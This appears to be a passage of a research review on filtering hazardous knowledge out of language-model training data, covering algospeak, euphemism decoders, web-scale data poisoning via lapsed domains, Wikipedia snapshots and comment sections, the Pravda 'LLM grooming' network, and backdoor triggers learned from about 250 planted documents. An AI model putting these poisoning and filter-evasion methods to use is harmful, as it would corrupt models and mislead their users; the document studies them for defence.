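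Moderation speeds this up. Social media users call the wording they use to avoid automated moderation "algospeak". Examples include "unalive" and "clock app" for TikTok. Daniel Klug co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak. In June 2022, the researchers collected 70 examples and searched TikTok for each. Three searches returned a reminder of the rules or a helpline number instead of videos, so the platform was already flagging those codes. The researchers then interviewed 19 people who made TikTok videos. Many had learned by trial and error which words got a video taken down, and they changed their wording accordingly. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug explains that the platform soon detects a misspelling and users move on to new codes, images or gestures. A filter that screens only text can't detect the images or gestures.

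The users in these studies coined new words in response to TikTok, Baidu or the police, but the words also reach the web pages that developers collect for training data. A training-data filter's recall on this kind of writing can therefore fall from one year to the next even though nobody has tried to evade the filter. Developers don't have to keep up with new terms every day, as platforms do, but they need a new list of terms for each new corpus and a new sample for measuring recall.

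### Trade slang and technical writing

Most of the words in these studies name things for sale. A buyer and a seller only have to agree on what to call the goods, so they can easily change the name. Someone who explains how to do something technical needs dozens of exact terms, and readers have to understand all of them. Scientists also standardise their vocabulary so that people in other countries can follow it. A blocklist drawn from research papers, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, would therefore probably go out of date much more slowly than a list of trade slang, but none of these studies followed technical vocabulary over time.

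The hacking forums come closest to technical writing, and their vocabulary did change. Members often named programs after mythological figures, and Cantreader reported these names along with the slang. Such a name may be new only because the program is new. Dangerous technical subjects also gain new methods with new names, so even a good scientific blocklist needs updating.

A model would also learn different things from coded marketplace posts than from coded technical documents. An advertisement in slang gives an item's availability and price. Missing it lowers a filter's recall, but the model may learn little that anyone could use. The decay rates in these studies are good evidence that word lists become outdated, but weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge would get through as a result.

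### Decoders in the hands of censors

A program that decodes euphemisms is useful to a censor. *Position* argues that methods for keeping models safe are dual-use because whoever controls them decides what counts as harmful. It cites a 2024 newspaper report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" material and building a set of keywords that conflict with official values. The argument also applies well to euphemism decoders, which the paper does not discuss. Zhu and colleagues' method takes a list of target words and a body of text, and needs no labelled examples. Someone could replace the target words with the names of banned political events to find the terms people use instead.

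Many people who use coded language aren't discussing anything dangerous. The TikTok creators whom Klug and his colleagues interviewed used it for sex education, gay and lesbian life and jokes, because they believed that the platform wrongly removed videos containing the plain words. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, told Yates of the university's news bureau that TikTok's moderation falls disproportionately on users who are already marginalised. A decoder would expose these users first, and a careless filter that relied on one could remove their writing from a model's training data.

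*Position* notes that some readers may see jailbreaks as a kind of insurance for freedom, since people under a repressive government can use them to get information that a model would otherwise withhold. Filtering also removes this option, which other safeguards leave open, because jailbreaks do not help with a subject that the model never learned.

The best reply is that a censor would gain little from another decoder. States that control the internet can already employ people to read posts, maintain their own keyword lists and ban foreign models. *Position* acknowledges such bans as an objection to its own case. The main methods have also been public since 2021 or earlier, so a developer who declined to use them would not keep them from a censor and would leave coded hazardous text in the corpus.

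That reply is strong but incomplete. Staff at Baidu who worked on Yang and colleagues' study added many of the phrases it found to the company's internal blacklist, which had until then depended on manual inspection. The phrases concerned gambling, pornography and similar trades, but an automated method still improved on what an organisation with ample staff already had. Publishing a better general-purpose decoder can therefore give censors some help. Using an existing one to screen training data for weapons biology helps them much less, and does not delete anyone's post or identify its writer.

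*Position* asks developers to open their methods and data at least to independent auditors, and calls for enough competing models that no single developer's choices decide what people can find out. It does not call for an end to this kind of research. An audit would suit a filter that decodes slang, since an auditor could check that the target words are limited to weapons biology and read a sample of the removed documents.

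## Text planted on the web to enter training data

Some people publish text because they hope language models will learn from it. People who write "unalive" on TikTok, by contrast, want to get past a moderator, and their words reach training data by accident. To reach a model, planted text has to be published where developers will collect it and then survive cleaning and filtering.

### Altering sources that developers are known to use

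Hundreds of papers on tampering with training data assume that an attacker can change the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption and found two weaknesses in web-scale datasets.

One attack affects large collections of captioned images. Their maintainers usually publish only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. If a site's domain name lapses, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. Researchers calculated that $60 a year would have been enough to control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each of ten datasets. They bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images from them and counted the requests. Over six months, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times.

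The other weakness, which matters more for text, is that a bad edit can be saved in a copy of a website before anyone removes it. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but an edit that survives until Wikipedia copies the page stays in that copy permanently. Without editing anything, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got changes into 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a copy. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent. They expect Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep the real figures well below these estimates.

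They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to tamper with images. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found no such case in a second dataset of about 400 million images.

Some maintainers then improved their defences. Six of the ten datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program. The check can also reject harmless images. Of the 2.9 million images still online from a dataset collected in 2018, only 1.1 million match their original hashes, and many of the rest have probably just been resized or saved in another format. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended waiting about a day before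 finalising each copy, so that editors can catch more vandalism. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the procedure.

These remedies do little for Common Crawl. A matching hash shows that a page has not changed since someone listed it, but the page may have been harmful from the start. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editor who could spot a malicious page.

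### Comments on other people's pages

Common Crawl also supplies most pretraining text. It accounts for 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, while Wikipedia accounts for 0.067 per cent. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies ordinary web pages where visitors can leave comments. It also estimates how many planted comments would remain after a developer cleaned the data, which earlier work on planted text did not do.

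Their estimate multiplies three probabilities.

| Condition | Probability | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | A program looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl |
| The planted comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% | They replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of pages |
| The page passes the cleaning filters | 5.5% | They ran the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 used |
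| All three | 0.13% | 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 |

The paper's introduction gives the result as 0.15 per cent, but the three factors multiply to 0.134 per cent, so 0.13 is the better figure. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The first of three cleaning steps, a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. Checks that the page was in English let through 40.4 per cent of those, and a classifier trained to recognise good writing let through 47.1 per cent of what was left, or about 5.5 per cent of the original pages. Pages with their original comments passed slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent overall, but Graf and colleagues do not regard the difference as significant. The comments averaged 37.5 words and evidently had little effect on whether a page passed.

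The 0.13 per cent is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl. For a page that already has comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes that someone plants text on every page with a comment section, and its two figures are shares of different things, the crawled pages and the finished corpus. Their more useful estimate is that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which another team found was enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model.

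The first factor is probably too high. In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted them from visitors without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall chance from 0.13 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that some sites also block automated posting in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't show.

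Automatically placed advertisements turned out not to be a workable way to plant text in training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but three-quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The 5.6 per cent that did contain text held only Google's suggested search topics and stray computer code. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which site owners publish themselves.

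### Rewriting the text before training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether planted text would survive this step, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| What the planted text contained | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
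| A trigger word followed by an unsafe answer | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A trigger word followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger word followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed odd strings of characters but kept about two-thirds of the claims, which makes it an unreliable way to remove propaganda. The test did not include technical know-how, which would probably survive in the same way because it doesn't depend on one exact string. However, a small error in a quantity or a step could make it useless.

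### What planted text did to the models

Graf and colleagues trained models on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with small amounts of planted text that favoured one name in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they planted 40 short questions with answers and kept 20 others for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text scored between 51 and 57 per cent.

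The table shows how many points the planted text added to the score. The percentages in the headings are the planted text's share of the training tokens. "Tuned" models were trained further on chat and safety examples to turn them from raw models into assistants.

| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
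| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the highest rate of planted text moved models of every size by about 20 points. At the lowest rate, the effect was larger in larger models. Size itself may have little to do with this, because Graf and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text. At the same rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 times as much planted text as the smallest one.

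Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift at the highest rate, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. With only 20 test questions for each pair of names, the two or three points that remain in the largest model could be noise. Before tuning, planted plain prose worked about as well as planted text laid out as a chat, but after tuning, plain prose had no measurable effect on the largest model.

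Planted text may still be harmful after tuning. The researchers tested only small models and one tuning recipe, and a preference between two car makers is the sort of thing that training an assistant to sound balanced would weaken. Tuning may also hide a fact without removing it, and a user who downloads the model's weights can then bring it out with further training.

The planting rates are also hard to compare with the estimate for comments. A 37-word comment is a small part of most web pages, so even if 0.13 per cent of pages carried one, the share of planted tokens would be well below 0.1 per cent. The lower planting rates are therefore more realistic.

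### Adding a hazard filter to the estimate

The filters in this estimate target badly written, repetitive and non-English pages rather than hazardous content, so the 5.5 per cent does not show how a filter for weapons biology would treat planted text. Graf and colleagues also used a single open set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter or looser.

A hazard filter adds a fourth factor to the product, its miss rate on text written in the planted style. The imaginary chess filter, for example, removes 95 per cent of plain documents, 40 per cent of paraphrased ones and 5 per cent of those that use club nicknames. If someone tried to plant text on a million randomly chosen pages, about 1,340 of the pages would get through the first three stages. The chess filter would then let through about 67 if the text were plain, 810 if it were paraphrased and 1,280 if it used nicknames.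 The calculation treats the stages as independent, which they may not be. It still shows that a good hazard filter greatly reduces planted text only if the writer uses a style the filter detects.

The calculation also assumes that the filter works as well on a short comment in an unrelated page as on a whole document about the hazardous subject, though it would probably do worse on the comment.

### The Pravda network

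The best-known attempt to influence language models through the web is a group of sites called Pravda (Russian for "truth"). The sites mostly repost and machine-translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* reports that the group has 182 domains and subdomains, targets at least 74 countries and regions, and has very few human readers.

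People hardly read the sites, so the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, looked for another purpose. Its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), concludes that the network appears to be designed to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, which the organisation called "LLM grooming". The organisation infers this from how the sites look and how much they publish. There is also a statement of intent from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that more varied information has more influence on the training of future AI, as The Decoder reported.

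A week or so later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. According to The Decoder, they identified the claims as disinformation in 48 per cent and gave no clear answer in 18 per cent.

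Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its rules for scoring answers, and that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety measures. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

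Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search engine returns whatever it can find. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations, and the other 20 came from prompts the researchers modelled on very specific Pravda stories. The researchers' three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompt.

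That argument is weaker than it looks, because either explanation would predict citations on obscure subjects. Planted pages would have most effect where few other pages cover the subject. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids on purpose, but they doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, takes a middle position, attributing some chatbot errors to disinformation that spread without aiming at AI and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

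Later tests support the claim that thin coverage matters most. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers each. The British think tank Demos tested five companies' models on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. According to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, a Latvian news report on the study, the models' answers served the propaganda 16.6 per cent of the time and rejected it 52 per cent of the time. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German-language Pravda site, but that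 chatbots cited the network in only two of NDR's 30 queries. The figures range from 7 to 70 per cent partly because the teams counted different things, and partly because some looked for the subjects on which a chatbot was most likely to fail.

### Search results and training data

Almost all of this evidence concerns chatbots that search the web while they answer. Such a chatbot can repeat a page that appeared yesterday, long after its training ended. Filtering the training data would not prevent this, but a developer can block the site from search. Demos also distinguishes planting text for live search from planting it for training. The American Sunlight Project later estimated, in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. This estimate also counts answers whether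 they come from live search or training, and it is the product of several rough figures, one of them based on the popularity of Google searches.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines training data directly by tracing the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, which has roughly two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it. The lowest planting rate in Graf and colleagues' experiment, 0.001 per cent, moved their largest untuned model by 11 points. However, all of that planted text pushed one preference, while the Pravda articles cover thousands of subjects.

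DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned Meta model, had memorized known articles by giving it an article's opening sentence and checking whether it continued with the rest. DFRLab could not test articles from the Pravda network this way because the network published most of them after December 2023, when the model's training data ends, so it tested other sources.

- The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
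- It did not reproduce articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Those pages load their text with code that Common Crawl does not run, so the archive had stored empty shells. Press releases from the same network, which were plain text, did get through, and the model could complete some of them.

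The first result is too weak to support DFRLab's conclusion that someone has already compromised training data. RT publishes openly for human readers, so a model that can recite one of its articles shows that Meta did not exclude the article, but not that RT planted it. The Doppelgänger result is also ambiguous. Meta may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, because models recite mainly what they have seen many times. DFRLab takes the model's failure to recite them as a sign that being in the archive does not guarantee being in the training data. That is true, but this test can't establish it.

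Planted text can also reach a corpus through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors who cited Pravda pages. These citations could bring the network's claims into a source that developers trust more than most of the web. A filter that checked where a page came from would remove the Pravda pages but keep the Wikipedia articles that repeat their claims.

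More such campaigns are likely. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports on leaked plans by Russian operators to build an alternative information system. According to a Spanish version of the story, Diario Financiero's *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA*, the creators of one file, dated January, say they had made 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. The plan does not name the sites. "Training" here may just mean getting chatbots to cite the pages, since an outsider cannot retrain a platform every month. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays to get chatbots to pick them up.

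### Who would plant hazardous know-how

The Pravda articles are written in plain language, and their publishers have no reason to disguise them. A filter for weapons biology is not designed to detect false stories about Ukraine, so a propagandist only has to get past the filters that remove poor writing. The same is true of someone who plants a hidden trigger. A writer who planted hazardous know-how would need to disguise it, because hazard filters are meant to catch it.

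Know-how is also harder to plant than a false claim for other reasons. A false claim works by repetition, and each copy can be a sentence long. The comments in Graf and colleagues' experiment could say that one car is better than another, or that the Sicilian Defence is better than the French, but 37 words cannot teach a beginner to play the Sicilian. Someone planting know-how must also understand the subject, and any mistake would be passed on to everyone who relied on the model. Graf and colleagues consider attackers who want to influence a model's users or make the model worse, but not attackers who want to teach it a dangerous skill.

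It is not obvious who would want to plant hazardous text in training data. Someone who already has the know-how and intends to use it gains nothing by teaching it to a model. Someone who wants to pass it to an accomplice can send a file, and the accomplice can put the file in a chatbot's prompt, where O'Brien and colleagues found that even filtered models can use it. Someone who plants the text has to wait months or years for a future model, without knowing whether the text got through, and has to publish it where the police can read it. A government with a weapons programme would normally want to keep its methods secret.

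Three other motives are more plausible. A group that wants as much harm as possible, and doesn't care who causes it, might value a model that can explain a method to thousands of strangers. Opponents of filtering might want to defeat it because they believe companies should not decide what a model learns, though most of them presumably care more about politics or ordinary medicine than about weapons. Someone might also want to embarrass a developer that had claimed its model lacked a dangerous capability, and a single convincing demonstration would be enough to do so.

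A movement with something like the last motive already exists. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways to feed falsehoods to AI systems. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. They want to make the systems useless, and nonsense serves that aim better than accurate technical instructions would.

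None of the studies or news reports discussed here describes anyone planting hazardous know-how for a model to learn. This is only weak evidence that it is rare, because a successful attempt would be hard to detect. Carlini and colleagues could check for tampering by comparing images with the originals, but an ordinary web page has no original to compare it with. A journalist can spot propaganda when a chatbot repeats it, whereas disguised know-how would be noticed only if someone asked the model the right technical question and could judge the answer. Developers, who are in the best position to look, do not publish what their filters remove, so outsiders would not hear about failed attempts either.

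## What a model learns from documents the filter misses

How much a filter's misses matter depends on what a model learns from them, which researchers can measure only by training models on filtered text. Rathi and Radford did this in the most detail, training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages after removing medicine and trying to keep biology.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

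Document-level filtering keeps or discards each document whole. In token-level filtering, a classifier judges each token using the words on both sides of it, and only the medical tokens are filtered out. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model neither sees it nor is trained to predict it.

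Token-level filtering suits a subject that appears in small amounts in most documents. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found medical tokens in about 77 per cent of documents, and in 37 per cent of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged only 18 per cent of documents, so at least 19 per cent of all documents passed the document filter even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical. Document filtering also removed a lot of non-medical text, because only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

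They then trained 521-million-parameter models with each method, filtering between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently preserved more of the models' ability in biology.

### Reading the 7,000-fold figure

Rathi and Radford mainly measure a model's loss on medical articles. Loss is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of its compute, and the token-removal model with less than a seven-thousandth. They call these "compute slowdowns" of 30 and 7,000 times.

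A 30-fold slowdown means the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters would. This conversion works because larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extending the trend beyond the models actually trained.

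The token filter worked far better than the document filter, even though the document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on held-out web pages and the token classifier had 0.89. The two scores count different things, and the document score treats a page with a few medical sentences as correctly kept.

Much of the difference between the two kinds of filter also did not show up in exam scores. Models trained with either kind scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, the document-filtered model did somewhat worse than the unfiltered one, while the token-filtered models gave about a tenth as many correct answers.

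Both slowdowns grew with model size, but each compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The filtered models' medical loss still fell as model size increased, only more slowly. An inability argument for a much larger model depends on how much that model has learned, and a large filtered model may have learned more than a small unfiltered one.

### Adding errors to the labels

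To test how much classifier mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their best token classifier's decisions between medical and non-medical, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error. Before any flipping, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Flipping 5 per cent of the decisions raises the error rate to about 15 per cent, and flipping 10 per cent raises it to about 19 per cent.

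The slowdown dropped sharply when the error rate rose slightly from its lowest level, and further errors made less and less difference. A likely reason is that a well-filtered corpus contains little medical text, so a small addition multiplies the amount the model reads. Missing 2 per cent of the medical text instead of 1 per cent doubles that amount, while missing 51 per cent instead of 50 barely changes it. A developer with a good filter therefore has more to lose from an overlooked group of documents than a developer with a poor one. The experiment doesn't cover error rates below 11 per cent, where a developer relying on an inability argument would want to be.

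Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, varied the miss rate more directly. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They had translated the stories themselves, so they knew which text was Spanish and could let through any share of it they chose. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few samples got through. In this corpus, though, 1 per cent of the Spanish is about 7 million tokens, far more text than the same miss rate would leave for a rare technical subject.

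Rathi and Radford also tested lowering the threshold as a remedy, until the filter removed nearly all the medical text along with a lot of ordinary text. Larger models learned enough from the remaining ordinary text to have fairly good general ability, while their medical ability was poor. The most aggressive filters still lowered performance on everything. They present a lower threshold as a way to use bad classifiers, but they tested it with their best one. Lowering the threshold also does little about disguised text that scores close to zero.

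Rathi and Radford found that a filter started 40 per cent of the way through training was about ten times less effective than one that ran from the start. A developer who discovers a new code word halfway through a training run and updates the filter would therefore undo only part of the effect of the documents it had missed.

### Misses in one branch of a subject

Random flips spread errors evenly over the whole subject, but a real filter tends to miss particular kinds of text. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents on each of 20 chess openings, and a filter meant to remove them all has 95 per cent recall. If its misses are random, about 50 documents on each opening remain, but if it fails on only one opening, all 1,000 documents on that opening remain and none on the other 19.

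The second model would know one opening thoroughly. On a four-option multiple-choice test that covered all 20 openings equally, it would score about 29 per cent if it got every question on that opening right and guessed the rest. Chance is 25 per cent, so a developer might well conclude that the model knew almost nothing. For a hazardous subject, knowing one complete method may matter more than knowing a little about many, and an average score doesn't show which of these a model has learned.

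Random flips also leave mostly single words whose neighbours the filter has masked or removed, whereas a missed document is a continuous explanation. The flipping experiment therefore probably understates what a model learns about the topic of a missed document. It may overstate the effect on the average score, because a model usually learns most from the first documents it reads about a topic, and random errors let through a few on every topic.

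Glarou and Jaggi tried a second defence that might counteract some of the documents the filter missed. While training a model on the filtered corpus, they paused every 50 steps to train it to predict the most medical of the removed documents less well. The model also got worse at medical articles and exam questions that were not among those documents. A document the filter missed is not among them either, and the model still trains on it, so the defence counteracts it only if the effect spreads to it.

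### How many documents are enough

Rathi and Radford worry that large enough models might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples a filter misses. In that case, the benefit of filtering would grow with model size up to a point and then shrink. Their models were too small to show whether this happens, and they recommend extending the experiments to models with more than 7 billion parameters.

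Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for the worry in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

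The trigger worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, with 13 billion, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

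Shilov and colleagues conclude from this result that larger models need more accurate classifiers, because a filter with the same miss rate lets more documents through when the corpus is larger.

A trigger is much simpler to learn than a technical subject. All 250 documents teach one association, and any gibberish counts as success, so the model has no details to get right. An account of the Sicilian Defence contains dozens of moves and reasons, and a wrong move can spoil the rest. The trigger phrase also has no other use in the corpus, so no other training text teaches a competing association. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data.

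O'Brien and colleagues' filtering results give a reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model technical knowledge. Their blocklist let about 375 million web pages through unchecked. If only one in a million of those contained proxy knowledge, the models read about 375 such pages, yet they showed almost no proxy knowledge when they had to answer questions without seeing the options. The pages probably covered many topics, so any single fact may not have appeared 250 times.

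In some cases, though, the number could be much smaller than 250. A model trained on a great deal of ordinary biology may lack only a few facts, and one document can contain all of them. Glarou and Jaggi found that filtered models needed little further training on medical articles to predict such articles as well as unfiltered models of the same size. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed about 130,000 tokens. The largest, with just over a billion, needed about 100,000, roughly the length of a novel, even though it started further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

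The models were trained on that text all at once, after pretraining, at a learning rate that the researchers had chosen to make it work fastest. Documents that a filter misses, by contrast, are scattered through billions of others. A model can also get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning to answer medical questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a novel's worth of missed text would give a model the missing knowledge, but it also doesn't suggest that larger models need more text.

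According to *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained without any images that a classifier had labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images, at a rate of 16.6 per cent in one set of runs. The classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so the true number in the training data may not have been zero. That could explain the result, but a model may also be able to combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

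### Repeated and reworded facts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, ran an earlier experiment that tracked the learning of single facts step by step. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and mixed in passages of invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different words, and the rest appeared once.

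Each time the passage appeared, the model gave the correct words a higher probability, and the gain then faded until the passage appeared again. The researchers tested the model on sentences from the passage, paraphrases of those sentences, and statements combining several of its facts. Identical copies raised the probabilities most at first, but the model also tended to forget them faster. By the end, paraphrased passages had produced about the same improvement as copies. With paraphrased passages, the model also did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals.

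Developers routinely remove duplicate documents from a corpus, but this would leave paraphrased versions in place. Ten missed documents that explain the same thing in different ways may therefore teach a model at least as much as ten copies would. Keyword lists also handle such paraphrases badly.

Chang and colleagues proposed that there is a "learnability threshold", below which a fact comes up so rarely that the model forgets it between appearances and never learns it, however long the training lasts. Such a threshold would make filters more effective, because removing most documents about a subject also lengthens the gaps between the rest. But the later result from Souly and colleagues shows that the threshold can't be the same for everything. In the training data of their largest models, the 250 planted documents were on average about a billion tokens apart, and the models still learned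 the trigger. A phrase with no other use may be easier to retain than a fact about a subject that many other documents discuss.

Chang and colleagues also compared model sizes. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each appearance of a fact than the one with 1 billion, but a model that had already trained on more text gained no more than a less trained one. If the effect of size holds for larger models, a missed document does more harm in a larger model, even when it makes up a smaller share of the corpus.

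### Text too disguised to learn from

The medical articles and invented facts in these experiments were all written in ordinary words. If text is disguised heavily enough to get past a filter, the disguise may also stop a model from learning much from the text.

The table illustrates this with rough numbers for the imaginary chess filter. The share that passes comes from the filter's recall on each style. The share that a model learns, compared with reading the same content in plain language, is a guess, included to show how the two shares combine.

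| Style | Passes the filter | Learned if it passes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Paraphrased | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Nicknames, with no explanation elsewhere | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Nicknames, explained in other documents | 95% | 50% | 48% |

On these numbers, unexplained nicknames are no more dangerous than plain text, although the filter misses almost all of them. Worst-case recall, which would be 5 per cent here, therefore exaggerates the danger they pose. Paraphrase is the bigger problem because it only slightly reduces what the model learns. It is also easier for a developer to work on, since a language model used as a filter caught nearly as much paraphrased text as plain text in tests by Cheruvu and colleagues.

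A model that has not seen a nickname explained will probably interpret it in its usual sense. Rathi and Radford's filtered models misinterpreted the word "cold" in a similar way. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F, and the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat. Their training data contained much more about cold weather than about colds.

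The French that GPT-2 learned from its English training documents is the closest example of a model learning from fragments. In one fragment that Rathi and Radford give, an English speaker says he isn't the cleverest man in the world and then adds, in French, that he is not a fool. The writer names the language, and the English half of the sentence helps convey what the French means. French also shares many words with English. Even with this help, GPT-2 learned only basic French, which people had to draw out with prompts.

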